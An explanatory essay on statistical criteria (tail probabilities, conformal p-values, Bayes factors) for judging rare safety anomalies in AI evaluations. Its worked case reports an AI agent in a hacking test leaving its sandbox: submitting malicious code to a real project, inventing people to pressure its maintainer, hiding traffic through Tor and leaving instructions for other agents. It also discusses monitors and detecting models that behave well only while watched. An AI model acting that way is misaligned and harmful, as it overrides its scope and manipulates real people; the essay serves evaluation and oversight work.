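# Tail probabilities or Bayesian model comparison: how to judge rare safety anomalies in AI evaluations

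## Two questions to ask of a surprising evaluation result

In an AI evaluation, a developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory gives an AI system tasks and records what it does. Occasionally the record contains a safety anomaly, which is a behaviour, or a rate of behaviour, that would matter for safety and that the expected system should not produce. The evaluators must then decide what to conclude about the system, usually from a handful of cases. Statistics offers two main criteria. The tail probability, better known as the p-value, measures how often a well-behaved system would produce data at least this extreme. Bayesian model comparison weighs rival explanations by how probable each made the observed data. The two criteria can support different conclusions from the same data, and statisticians have argued about them since the 1930s.

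### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it gave AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 attempts, or runs, on two such networks. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept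 it, but the maintainer refused.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs belonged to its model Mythos 5. The last row of the table follows by subtraction.

| AI model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
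|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

We can ask how often an acceptable model would do the same under the same conditions. If such a model, given a hard task and an open internet connection, strayed outside the exercise once in ten thousand runs, ten such runs out of 122 would be almost impossible. If it strayed once in ten runs, we would expect about twelve cases in 122, so the result would be ordinary, though few people would call that model acceptable. How surprising the result is depends on the assumed rate, which UK AISI does not give. UK AISI had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people, and after the incident it began to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

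The other question is which explanation makes the result most probable. One explanation is that a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope of the task. Another is that the model tends to pursue its goal regardless of scope. If the faulty prompt were the whole cause, the agent should not have misbehaved in runs with proper instructions, but UK AISI found that it did in some of them. This finding is much more probable under the second explanation, so it is evidence for that explanation even if we don't know how often acceptable models misbehave in general.

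Some striking observations are useless for such a comparison. Mythos 5 noticed that the maintainer's project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and often inferred that the maintainer was himself an AI agent and part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reject this inference in UK AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A human programmer who uses AI assistants would have the same file, so finding it does not help distinguish the two possibilities.

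### The terms, on three runs

The word "model" can mean either an AI model, which is the system under test, or a statistical model, which describes how often that system would produce each possible result. Both criteria are for judging statistical models.

In a made-up example, an evaluator runs an AI model three times on a task, and the model leaves the permitted scope in two of the runs. The *baseline model*, which textbooks call the null hypothesis, is the statistical description of how an acceptable system behaves. Here, an acceptable system has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the scope in each run, independent of the other runs. An *alternative* is a stated description of how the data would look if something were wrong. Here, the alternative is that the system leaves the scope in half of its runs.

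The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. Two bad runs out of three can happen in three orders, so their probability is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027 under the baseline and 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 under the alternative. A small likelihood is not enough to mark a result as an anomaly, because any exact result of a long test is improbable. In a thousand runs at a rate of one in ten, the most probable outcome is exactly 100 bad runs, and even that has a probability of only about 4 per cent. The two criteria differ in how they turn likelihoods into a measure of surprise.

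Testing against a baseline adds the probabilities of more extreme results to that of the observed result. *Herding cats?* (Fowlie, 2022), a physicist's lecture on both approaches, defines the p-value as the probability, given the null hypothesis, of data at least as extreme as those observed. In the small case, the only more extreme result is three bad runs out of three, which has a baseline probability of 0.001, so the *tail probability* is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028. This calculation assumes that the system is acceptable and does not take into account how common unacceptable systems are, so it cannot give the probability that the system is acceptable. People often read it that way, and Fowlie puts this first in a list of misconceptions.

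A tester can also fix a rule in advance, such as raising an alarm whenever two or more of the three runs go wrong. The *false alarm rate* of the rule is the probability that it flags a system for which the baseline is true, in this case 0.028. This equals the tail probability only because the observed result is exactly at the threshold. With three bad runs, the tail probability would have been 0.001, but the false alarm rate would still have been 0.028 because it doesn't depend on the observed result. The *power* of the rule is the probability that it flags a system that really is anomalous. Unlike the false alarm rate, it can only be calculated for a specific alternative. If the system goes wrong in one run out of two, the power is 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, so the rule would miss half of such systems. If it goes wrong in one run out of five, the power is only about 0.1.

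Comparing models leaves the unobserved results out and divides one likelihood by the other. The *likelihood ratio* is 0.375 / 0.027, or about 14: the alternative made the observed data 14 times as probable as the baseline did. The CLAUDE.md file is a case of a ratio of 1. To get from the ratio to a conclusion one needs the *prior odds*, the odds between the two hypotheses before the data came in. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after the data:

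posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing H1 for the alternative, H0 for the baseline and D for the data,

P(H1 | D) / P(H0 | D) = (P(H1) / P(H0)) × (P(D | H1) / P(D | H0)).

If the evaluator initially thought the alternative was ten times less probable than the baseline, the posterior odds are about 1.4 to 1 in its favour, or a probability of 58 per cent if there is no third hypothesis. If she initially thought it was a hundred times less probable, the same data would give it a probability of 12 per cent.

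The alternative in this case assumes one exact rate, but evaluators rarely know enough to specify one. When a hypothesis leaves a quantity open, the Bayesian averages its likelihood over a prior, a distribution that assigns a plausibility to each possible value. The ratio of the averages is the *Bayes factor*, which replaces the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible under the alternative, the average likelihood of two bad runs in three is 0.25 and the Bayes factor is about 9. It falls from 14 because the average includes rates that make this result unlikely.

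Prior odds can come from judgement or sometimes from a more solid source, the *base rate*, which is the share of cases that are truly anomalous before any test. For serious misconduct by AI models, this share can be very small. After three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic discovered a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

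### An older quarrel

These ideas predate AI. Ronald Fisher made significance tests popular in the 1920s and read a small p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then added the alternative hypothesis and, with it, a second kind of error: missing a real deviation. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) reports that this addition dismayed Fisher, who accused the two of mental confusion. Neyman and Pearson gave up the idea that a p-value measures evidence and treated tests as rules of conduct with known error rates. *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) records Fisher's reply that this might do for industrial quality control but hardly for science. Some AI evaluation is rather close to quality control, since it involves screening millions of outputs.

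*J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) describes a third approach, the significance tests that Harold Jeffreys published in 1935. He based them on the Bayes factor and gave each of the two hypotheses a prior probability of one half, which makes the posterior odds equal to the Bayes factor. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends error rates, applies the old dispute to AI in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* She argues that people who audit AI systems already reason as Neyman and Pearson did, because they ask how easily a method could have produced a favourable finding by mistake. Fowlie mentions a more conciliatory view, that the two schools answer different questions and neither is at fault when their answers differ.

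### A running example

UK AISI's figures are hard to use for comparing the two criteria, because nobody knows the baseline rate and the cases depend on one another. The 19 actions clustered into a few connected lines of behaviour, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Even the ten runs were not independent trials, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

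The following invented example avoids these problems. An evaluator gives a new AI model 2,000 separate tasks in a closed test environment. A monitor, a program that reads the model's outputs, flags any in which the model tries to reach a system outside that environment. Acceptable models produce such an output once in 1,000 tasks, so the evaluator should expect 2 flagged outputs, but she finds 6.

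If the trials are independent and all carry the same rate, the baseline gives exactly *k* flags a probability of

P(k) = C(2000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(2000 − k),

where C(2000, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 2,000 trials are flagged. Because the rate is small and the trials many, the simpler Poisson formula e^(−2) × 2^k / k! gives almost the same values. A tester who works with tail probabilities adds up P(6), P(7), P(8) and so on. One who compares models takes P(6) by itself and sets it against the probability of exactly six flags under a stated alternative, for instance that the new model fails 3 times in 1,000, or 10 times. Those two alternatives predict 6 and 20 flags, so they will not fare equally well, and the choice between them has to come from somewhere other than the count.

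### An output, a rate and a difference

"Is this an anomaly?" can stand for three separate tasks, and a good answer to one of them may be worthless for another.

An evaluator may want to know what a single output was, for example whether the model really tried to break out or only looked up a web address. The false alarm rate and the power then describe how well the monitor classifies individual transcripts. When UK AISI built a monitor to find cheating in its evaluations, it revised the tool several times to reduce false positives. It then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that staff had picked out by hand. Since the monitor would still miss some cheating, the institute presented its counts as lower bounds. In the running example, the evaluator would have to judge each of the six flagged outputs. Reading the transcripts provides far more information than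 the count alone, and may show that one output is harmless, or that one is so serious that the rate hardly matters.

A judgement about a model's failure rate also covers outputs that nobody has seen, and the rate depends on the setting as well as the model. Mythos 5's rate was 21 per cent (nine of 43 runs), but this was on one hacking exercise with open internet access and the filters off. UK AISI said that it had observed a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

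The remaining question is whether a new model differs from an old one or from its rivals. Anthropic restarted the exercise from a chosen point in the record of the attack on the open-source project and let several models continue from there. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent. This is good evidence that the models differ at that point. The 83 per cent does not estimate Mythos 5's general rate of attack, because each replay started from a moment that Anthropic had selected in a run that went wrong.

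The running example concerns one model and takes the rate of 1 in 1,000 as known. Suppose instead that the rate came from an older model, which produced 2 flagged outputs in 2,000 trials. The expected count is still 2 and the new count is still 6, but a model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500 could easily have produced those 2 flags as well. The evaluator is therefore comparing two uncertain rates, and 6 flags are weaker grounds for alarm than they would be against a rate established over a million trials.

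## The case for testing against a baseline

In the running example, the evaluator knows how often acceptable models trip the monitor, but not what might be wrong with the new one. Its training may have taught it to finish every task by any means, or it may have a fault that nobody has thought of yet. People who favour tail probabilities argue that she can still test it, because she needs only a description of how acceptable models behave, not a list of possible faults or prior odds on them. She also decides beforehand how often she is willing to raise a false alarm about an acceptable model, and the test guarantees that she will stay within that rate whatever faults unacceptable models have.

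### From six flags to a tail probability

The evaluator first chooses a *test statistic*, a number that grows as the data depart from the baseline. Here it is the number of flagged outputs. She could have used the longest streak of flags, but she has to choose before she sees the data, because almost any dataset looks extreme in some respect.

She then works out how the statistic would vary from one test to the next if the baseline were true. For 2,000 independent tasks and a rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula given earlier yields these probabilities:

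| Flagged outputs | Probability of exactly this many | Probability of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.271 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 0.0165 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.0045 |

Under the baseline, the tail probability of six or more flags is 0.0165, so about one acceptable model in 60 would do at least this badly.

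If the evaluator wants a rule rather than a measure, she sets a limit on the false alarm rate, say 5 per cent, and finds the lowest threshold that stays within it. A threshold of five flags would give a rate of 5.3 per cent, slightly over the limit, so she raises the alarm at six. Her false alarm rate is then 1.65 per cent, well below the limit, because she can't set the threshold between five and six.

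The calculation uses no assumptions about faulty models, so the 0.0165 stands even if she later discovers that the new model has a fault she had never imagined. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so she may still miss a faulty model. It also fails if the baseline is wrong, for example if the tasks are so similar that one flag makes the next more likely. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, therefore treats a small p-value as only an "indication" until someone has checked the assumptions behind it.

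### Ranking a run among clean ones

An evaluator often has no established rate, only a collection of runs in which she is confident nothing went wrong. She can still compute a tail probability with a method called *conformal inference*, which compares a new case with known clean ones by rank. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the usual procedure. She uses some of the clean runs to train a program that scores how suspicious a run looks. She sets the other *n* clean runs aside as a calibration set and scores those too. When a new run comes in, she scores it and computes

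p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 runs. Its chance of ranking first is therefore 1 in n + 1, and its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10 in n + 1. This holds for any distribution of scores and any scoring program, even a neural network that nobody understands. If 9 of 999 calibration runs score at least as high as the new one, the *conformal p-value* is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

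The p-value cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), because the 1 in the numerator remains even if no calibration run scores as high as the new one. With 999 clean runs, the minimum is 0.001. Even an undisguised attempt to steal passwords can get no lower p-value than a run that narrowly beats the highest calibration score. To report a p-value of one in a million, an evaluator needs at least 999,999 clean runs.

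The false alarm guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn, as Bates and colleagues stress, and she has only one. Suppose she flags every run that scores above all of her 999 clean ones. Averaged over calibration sets, she flags one clean run in 1,000. But about one evaluator in 20 will happen to draw a set with no high scores in it, and her true false alarm rate will be above 3 in 1,000. In 2,000 tasks she should expect more than six flags from an acceptable model. To prevent this, Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of evaluators, such as 95 per cent, but using them means missing more real outliers.

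A shared calibration set also causes trouble when she pools results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the calibration set determines the p-value for each score, so an unlucky set distorts all the p-values together. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one verdict, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three new cases for every calibration case, a combined test meant to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5 per cent.

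Some of the supposedly clean runs may contain misconduct. If ten of the 999 contain misconduct that nobody noticed, and all ten score higher than a new bad run, the new run's p-value is 0.011 instead of 0.001. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually makes the test too cautious, so it misses some real outliers but doesn't raise more false alarms. The exception is contamination that scores lower than ordinary clean data, which can push the false alarm rate above its limit. The paper rules this out if the scoring program is fairly accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. An evaluator who suspects that a model hides its misconduct can't simply assume the second condition.

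### Mayo's defence

A low rate of false alarms over many tests is useful to an institute that tests many models, but it is less obvious why it should matter to someone evaluating just one. Mayo argues that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false, a requirement she calls *severity*. Error rates matter to the single case because they describe how well the method could have found the mistake. *Error Statistics* (2011) contrasts this use of probability, to measure how reliably a method detects errors, with the Bayesian use, to measure how strongly someone should believe a hypothesis.

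In the case of the six flags, the claim is that the new model's rate is above 1 in 1,000. If the claim were false, the probability of seeing fewer than six flags would be at least 0.98. The evaluator saw six, so the claim has passed a severe test.

This establishes that the rate is too high but not by how much, and a small p-value is often mistaken for a large effect. Mayo's remedy is to repeat the calculation for higher rates:

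| Claim about the new model's rate | Probability of six or more flags at exactly that rate | Severity of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| above 1 in 1,000 | 0.0165 | 0.98 |
| above 1.5 in 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.92 |
| above 2 in 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| above 3 in 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The six flags are good evidence that the new model's rate is above 1 in 1,000, but only weak evidence that it is above 2 in 1,000. The observed rate of 3 in 1,000 therefore gives little support to the claim that the model is three times as bad as an acceptable one. As the last row shows, a model with a rate of exactly 3 in 1,000 would produce six or more flags more often than not, so six flags can't show that the rate is higher than that.

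Mayo also argues that a tester is better off without a specific alternative. The alternative to "the rate is at most 1 in 1,000" is that the rate is higher, and the two cover every possibility within the statistical model. When a Bayesian compares two particular hypotheses, both may be wrong. She takes an example from her critics van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers: a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours the hypothesis that 90 per cent of swans are white by an infinite ratio. Yet seeing one white swan does almost nothing to rule out 30 per cent or 60 per cent. She also quotes the statistician George Barnard's observation that one can always invent a rival hypothesis on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". Mayo grants that her objection applies to Bayes factors used as tests, not to Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian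 who spreads her prior over every possible rate leaves nothing out, but she then has to defend the prior.

On this defence, rejecting the baseline gives evidence only about a rate. The six flags are not evidence that the model wants to escape, or that it wants anything. In her *Response to Ben Recht's post (“What is Statistics' Purpose?”)* (2024), Mayo calls it a fallacy to go from rejecting a null hypothesis to accepting a favoured theory about the cause, and severe testing exists to block that step.

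### Right output, wrong reason

All of these tests need some visible sign of trouble, such as a flag or a high score, but a capable model might have a bad reason for producing an output that looks normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, has proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*. This method applies the same logic to a model's internal workings, by describing the normal case in detail and treating whatever the description doesn't cover as suspect.

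ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there, but the model could predict footage of an undisturbed diamond even if a thief will swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras. ARC would start from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. Researchers would use these cases to explain how the model's internal calculations lead it to predict that the diamond will appear, then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. If a thief is going to hold a picture in front of the lens, the model has to take the picture into account to predict the image correctly, so the usual explanation, in which light reflects off a stable object, no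 longer applies.

The check does not require anyone to have thought of pictures, fakes or any other trick, so ARC hopes it could also catch a model that behaves well in training only to stay in use and later acts against its owners. Even if the same parts of the model produce both kinds of behaviour, the reasons for its answers would change.

No trusted set is perfectly clean, so ARC allows for a tolerance, ε. Suppose the prediction can come about in many separate ways, each responsible for some share of the trusted cases. ARC doesn't know which ways are bad, but believes that the bad ones together account for a share smaller than ε. Any collection of ways that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could then be the complete set of good ones. If any such collection fails to explain the prediction in a new case, ARC treats that case as abnormal.

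The rule is cautious and produces false alarms. In ARC's example, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common, innocent reasons for a diamond to stay where it is. Each reason is rare enough to leave out, so the rule can't distinguish it from tampering. A worse problem arises when circumstances change. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the trusted cases, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason and the method may flag it. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both the camera and the plate through the same fact, that the diamond is still there, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

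Mechanistic anomaly detection shares the appeal of a significance test, since it describes only normal behaviour, but it has no counterpart to the 0.0165 because nobody can yet calculate how often it would flag an acceptable model. Some researchers have built practical versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, also defines normal behaviour by a trusted set. ARC's own version remains an idea. In a more recent essay, an ARC researcher lists it as an optional part of the group's plan, says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". ARC is working first on how to find explanations, which Paul Christiano, who returned to run the group in 2026, considers the likely bottleneck. In *Returning to ARC* he gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious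 goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

### Objections and replies

A p-value is not the probability that the model is acceptable, and critics object that it therefore isn't what people want to know. The two numbers can be far apart. *The "P-values overstate the evidence against the null" fallacy* (2017) discusses a well-known calculation by Berger and Sellke, who gave a null hypothesis a prior probability of one half and spread the other half over the alternatives. After a result with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which a tester would have counted against the null hypothesis, its probability rose from 0.5 to 0.82.

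Defenders of the p-value blame the prior, which puts half the probability on one exact value and spreads the rest so thinly that the alternatives close to the data get almost none. Casella and Roger Berger said that this biases the comparison in favour of the null hypothesis as much as possible. In the running example, it would mean a 50 per cent belief that the new model's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, which no evaluator would hold. Mayo (2017) adds that a p-value can't be "invalid" for failing to match a posterior probability, since the two measure different things. The p-value is therefore not wrong, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to decide whether to approve the model and would like to know how probable it is that the model is acceptable.

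Another complaint is that the tail probability counts results that never happened. The evaluator saw six flags, but 0.0045 of the 0.0165 probability of "six or more" comes from seven or more. Bayesians who accept the *likelihood principle* object to this because they hold that all the evidence lies in how probable each hypothesis made the actual data.

Mayo counts results that didn't occur because she thinks evidence depends on what the method would have done in other circumstances. An evaluator who raises the alarm at six flags would also raise it at seven, so the false alarm rate of her rule has to include both. The p-value of an observed result is the false alarm rate of the strictest such rule that would still have raised the alarm. This won't persuade someone who accepts the likelihood principle and thinks a rule's false alarm rate has no bearing on what the data show. The two sides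 disagree about what evidence is, so more data couldn't settle the dispute.

The objection that matters most in practice is that every real baseline is slightly wrong. Suppose the new tasks mention web addresses a little more often than the old ones, so an acceptable model now trips the monitor 1.1 times in 1,000 tasks instead of once. Over 2,000 tasks, this raises the expected number of flags from 2 to 2.2, a difference too small to notice. Over two million tasks, it raises the expected number from 2,000 to 2,200, and the tail probability of 2,200 flags under the old baseline is below one in 100,000. The evaluator would confidently reject the baseline because of a difference that has no bearing on safety. AI evaluators can often run many tasks at little cost, so they will encounter this problem more easily than, say, medical researchers.

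The usual reply is to test against a stated tolerance instead of an exact value. Before the test, the evaluator decides the highest rate she would accept. If it is 2 in 1,000, the baseline becomes "at most 2 in 1,000". She calculates the tail probability at that limit, where it is largest, so the false alarm guarantee also covers every lower rate. The 2,200 flags in two million tasks are then no concern, since she would expect 4,000 at the limit. In the running example she would expect four flags in 2,000 tasks at the limit, and the probability of six or more is 0.21, compared with one in 60 under the exact baseline. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, she would need nine flags to conclude that the model exceeds her tolerance.

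But a result of 0.21 does not show that the model's rate is within the tolerance. Mayo points out that a tester can reverse the hypotheses when overlooking an increase would be the more serious error, as it may be with a dangerous AI model. The evaluator would then presume that the rate is at least 2 in 1,000 and ask whether there are surprisingly few flags. At exactly that rate, the probability of six or fewer flags is 0.89, so six is not surprisingly few. Six flags in 2,000 tasks therefore don't establish whether the model exceeds the tolerance, and the evaluator needs more tasks.

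Running more tasks improves the evaluator's chance of catching a bad model, but doesn't by itself make false alarms rarer. If she keeps a 5 per cent limit, up to one in 20 models exactly at the tolerance will fail, whether she runs two thousand tasks or two million. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* proves a related result about Mayo's measure: judging by severity does not converge on the right answer as the sample grows unless the tester also raises the severity she requires. An evaluator with millions of tasks should use a limit far stricter than 5 per cent, since she would still have a good chance of catching a bad model.

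She also has to choose a tolerance. Two escape attempts in 1,000 tasks may be acceptable if the attempts are clumsy and the environment is closed, but not if one success could do serious harm. To set the tolerance, she therefore has to consider what the failures might be, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. She still doesn't have to say how probable each kind of failure is or what data it would produce.

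## The case for comparing rival models

Supporters of model comparison would ask the evaluator how probable each kind of failure is and what data it would produce. They hold that an improbable result counts against one explanation only if another explanation made it more probable, so the six flags are not evidence of anything until she has an alternative to compare with the baseline. This takes more work, but it can give her evidence that the new model is acceptable, whereas a significance test can only fail to find evidence that it isn't. She also gets a probability for each hypothesis, which she can weigh alongside the harm of delaying a good model or releasing a bad one.

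### Evidence for one model against another

Fowlie argues that, by the laws of probability, a comparison of two models should depend only on how well each predicted the observed data. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert (2013) describes the Bayes factor as relative and the p-value as absolute, because a p-value needs only the baseline.

The difference matters most when the only serious alternative predicts a result far from the one observed. Suppose that the one fault known to affect this kind of AI model makes it reach outside the test environment in 10 of every 1,000 tasks. A model with that fault should produce about 20 flags in 2,000 tasks, and the probability of exactly six is 0.00017. Under the baseline, the probability of six flags is 0.012, so the result favours the baseline by about 70 to 1. Yet a tester with a 5 per cent limit on false alarms would have raised the alarm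 at six. If the evaluator is sure that one of the two hypotheses is right, six flags should reassure her that the model doesn't have the fault, but she can't tell from a Bayes factor whether both hypotheses are wrong.

A milder fault, with a rate of 3 in 1,000, fits the data much better, and here the comparison can follow the test task by task. A flagged output is three times as probable under this alternative as under the baseline (0.003 against 0.001), so each flag triples the odds on the alternative. An unflagged output is slightly more probable under the baseline (0.999 against 0.997), so each one multiplies the odds by about 0.998. Six flags and 1,994 unflagged outputs together give

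3^6 × (0.997 / 0.999)^1994 = 729 × 0.0184 ≈ 13.4.

With three flags instead of six, the product would be about 0.5, which favours the baseline by 2 to 1. Two flags would favour it by 6 to 1. A tester who finds three flags gets a tail probability of 0.32 and can report only that acceptable models often produce at least three. A test too short to reveal anything could also give a large tail probability, but its Bayes factor would stay close to 1.

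### The marginal likelihood

If the evaluator doesn't know a fault's exact rate, the Bayes factor uses the average likelihood, as in the three-run example. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, calls this average the *marginal likelihood* and defines it as

m(D) = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where θ is the unknown rate, L(θ) is the probability of the data D at that rate, and π(θ) is the prior. For a hypothesis that fixes the rate, as the baseline does, there is nothing to average and the marginal likelihood is the ordinary likelihood.

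A textbook chapter, *Introduction to Bayesian Model Comparison*, estimates the same quantity, the marginal likelihood, by simulation. Each of many runs draws a rate at random from the prior and simulates the test at that rate. The estimate is the share of runs that give exactly the observed result.

Averaging penalises vague hypotheses without an added penalty. The probabilities a hypothesis assigns to all possible results must sum to 1, so one that allows for a wide range of results can't assign much to any of them. The textbook compares a coin that must be very nearly fair with a coin that could have any bias. After 11 heads in 20 flips, the data favour the nearly fair coin by about 3.3 to 1, even though the other hypothesis includes a bias of exactly 11 in 20. Most of the biases it allows make 11 heads very improbable, and the average weights every bias equally. After 15 heads, the data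 favour the unrestricted coin by about 3 to 1, because a nearly fair coin would rarely land so far from half.

In *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, Cousins (2013) explains that the Bayes factor for a vague alternative is the likelihood ratio at the alternative's best-fitting value, which measures fit, multiplied by an "Ockham factor", which penalizes the alternative by shrinking as its prior spreads out. The name refers to Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations.

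### Three alternatives for the six flags

Suppose the evaluator had written down one of three alternatives before the test. The first is a rate of exactly 3 in 1,000. In the second, every rate from 1 to 10 in 1,000 is equally plausible, and in the third, every rate from 0 to 1 is. The probability of six flags under the baseline is 0.0120 in all three comparisons. The last column is calculated with prior odds of 1 in 1,000 on the alternative.

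| Alternative | Probability of six flags | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 0.161 | 13 to 1 against the baseline | 1.3% |
| 1 to 10 in 1,000 | 0.055 | 4.6 to 1 against the baseline | 0.46% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0005 | 24 to 1 for the baseline | 0.004% |

The second alternative includes the rate of 3 in 1,000 but also many rates that fit badly. A third of its range lies above 7 in 1,000, where six flags are less probable than under the baseline. The Ockham factor of 0.34 reduces 13.4 to 4.6.

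The third alternative makes definite and rather strange predictions, even though it sounds like an admission of ignorance. It gives every count from 0 to 2,000 the same probability, 1 in 2,001, which implies an even chance that the model tries to escape in more than half its tasks. Six flags fit that hypothesis very poorly. Its Ockham factor is 0.003, which is small enough to reverse the direction of the evidence.

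No rate fits six flags in 2,000 tasks better than 3 in 1,000, because that is the observed rate. The Bayes factor of 13 is therefore the maximum for any alternative hypothesis about the rate, and an evaluator who chose her alternative after seeing the data could always claim it. So with prior odds of 1 in 1,000, the count alone can't raise the probability of a fault above 1.3 per cent. This figure is close to the tail probability of 1.65 per cent only by coincidence.

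Jeffreys proposed a verbal scale for judging how strong a Bayes factor such as 13 to 1 is. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) reports that the scale calls a factor above 100 decisive and one between about 32 and 100 very strong. Robert thinks the scale has very little justification, since it ignores the models, the sample size and the prior. An evaluator doesn't need the labels if she has prior odds and some idea of how much harm a wrong decision would do. Depending on these, 13 to 1 could be enough to settle the matter or could barely change her conclusion.

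### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The six flags had a small tail probability, yet they favoured the baseline over the third alternative. Jeffreys noticed in 1939 that tail probabilities and Bayes factors respond differently to sample size. In 1957 the statistician Dennis Lindley showed that for any fixed p-value, however small, the Bayes factor will favour the null hypothesis by any given amount if the sample is large enough. Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, which affects the Bayes factor just as much.

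The standard case uses a bell-shaped (normal) distribution for the data and another, centred on the baseline value, for the prior under the alternative. Let z be the distance of the result from the baseline in standard errors, and k the prior variance divided by the sampling variance, which is the square of the standard error. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives the Bayes factor in favour of the baseline as

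BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp(−z²k / (2(1 + k))).

For large k, the exponential is close to exp(−z²/2), which measures how badly the baseline fits. The square root is close to the prior's width in standard errors, which penalizes the alternative for being vague.

Suppose a developer runs two versions of an AI model on the same million tasks to see whether their average scores differ. The difference on a single task has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error of the average is 0.001 points. The developer finds an average difference of 0.003 points, three standard errors from zero, with a two-sided p-value of 0.003. Under the alternative, the developer's prior for the true difference has a standard deviation of 1 point. The prior variance is then a million times the sampling variance, and

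BF01 ≈ 1,000 × 0.0111 ≈ 11.

The p-value counts strongly against the baseline, but the Bayes factor favours the baseline by 11 to 1. The result was three standard errors from the baseline's prediction, which is a poor fit. The alternative fit even worse, because it put nearly all of its probability on differences many times larger than 0.003.

Robert doesn't regard this as a contradiction, and he objects to the usual way of stating the paradox, in which z stays fixed while the sample grows. If the true difference really were 0.003 points, four million tasks would halve the standard error and put the result about six standard errors from the baseline. With the same wide prior, the formula then gives a Bayes factor of more than 30,000 to 1 against the baseline. If there were no true difference, z would stay small and the Bayes factor would increasingly favour the baseline. With enough data,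 the Bayes factor therefore favours the correct model in either case, though that may be little help to a developer who has to decide after one million tasks.

The dependence on the prior is harder to dismiss. Lovric proves that whenever a result is more than one standard error from the baseline, the evidence switches between favoring the baseline and counting against it at some prior width. For a result three standard errors from the baseline, the switch happens at a k of about 8,093, when the prior is about 90 standard errors wide. If the developer had given the prior a standard deviation of 0.05 points instead of 1, the same million tasks would have counted against the baseline.

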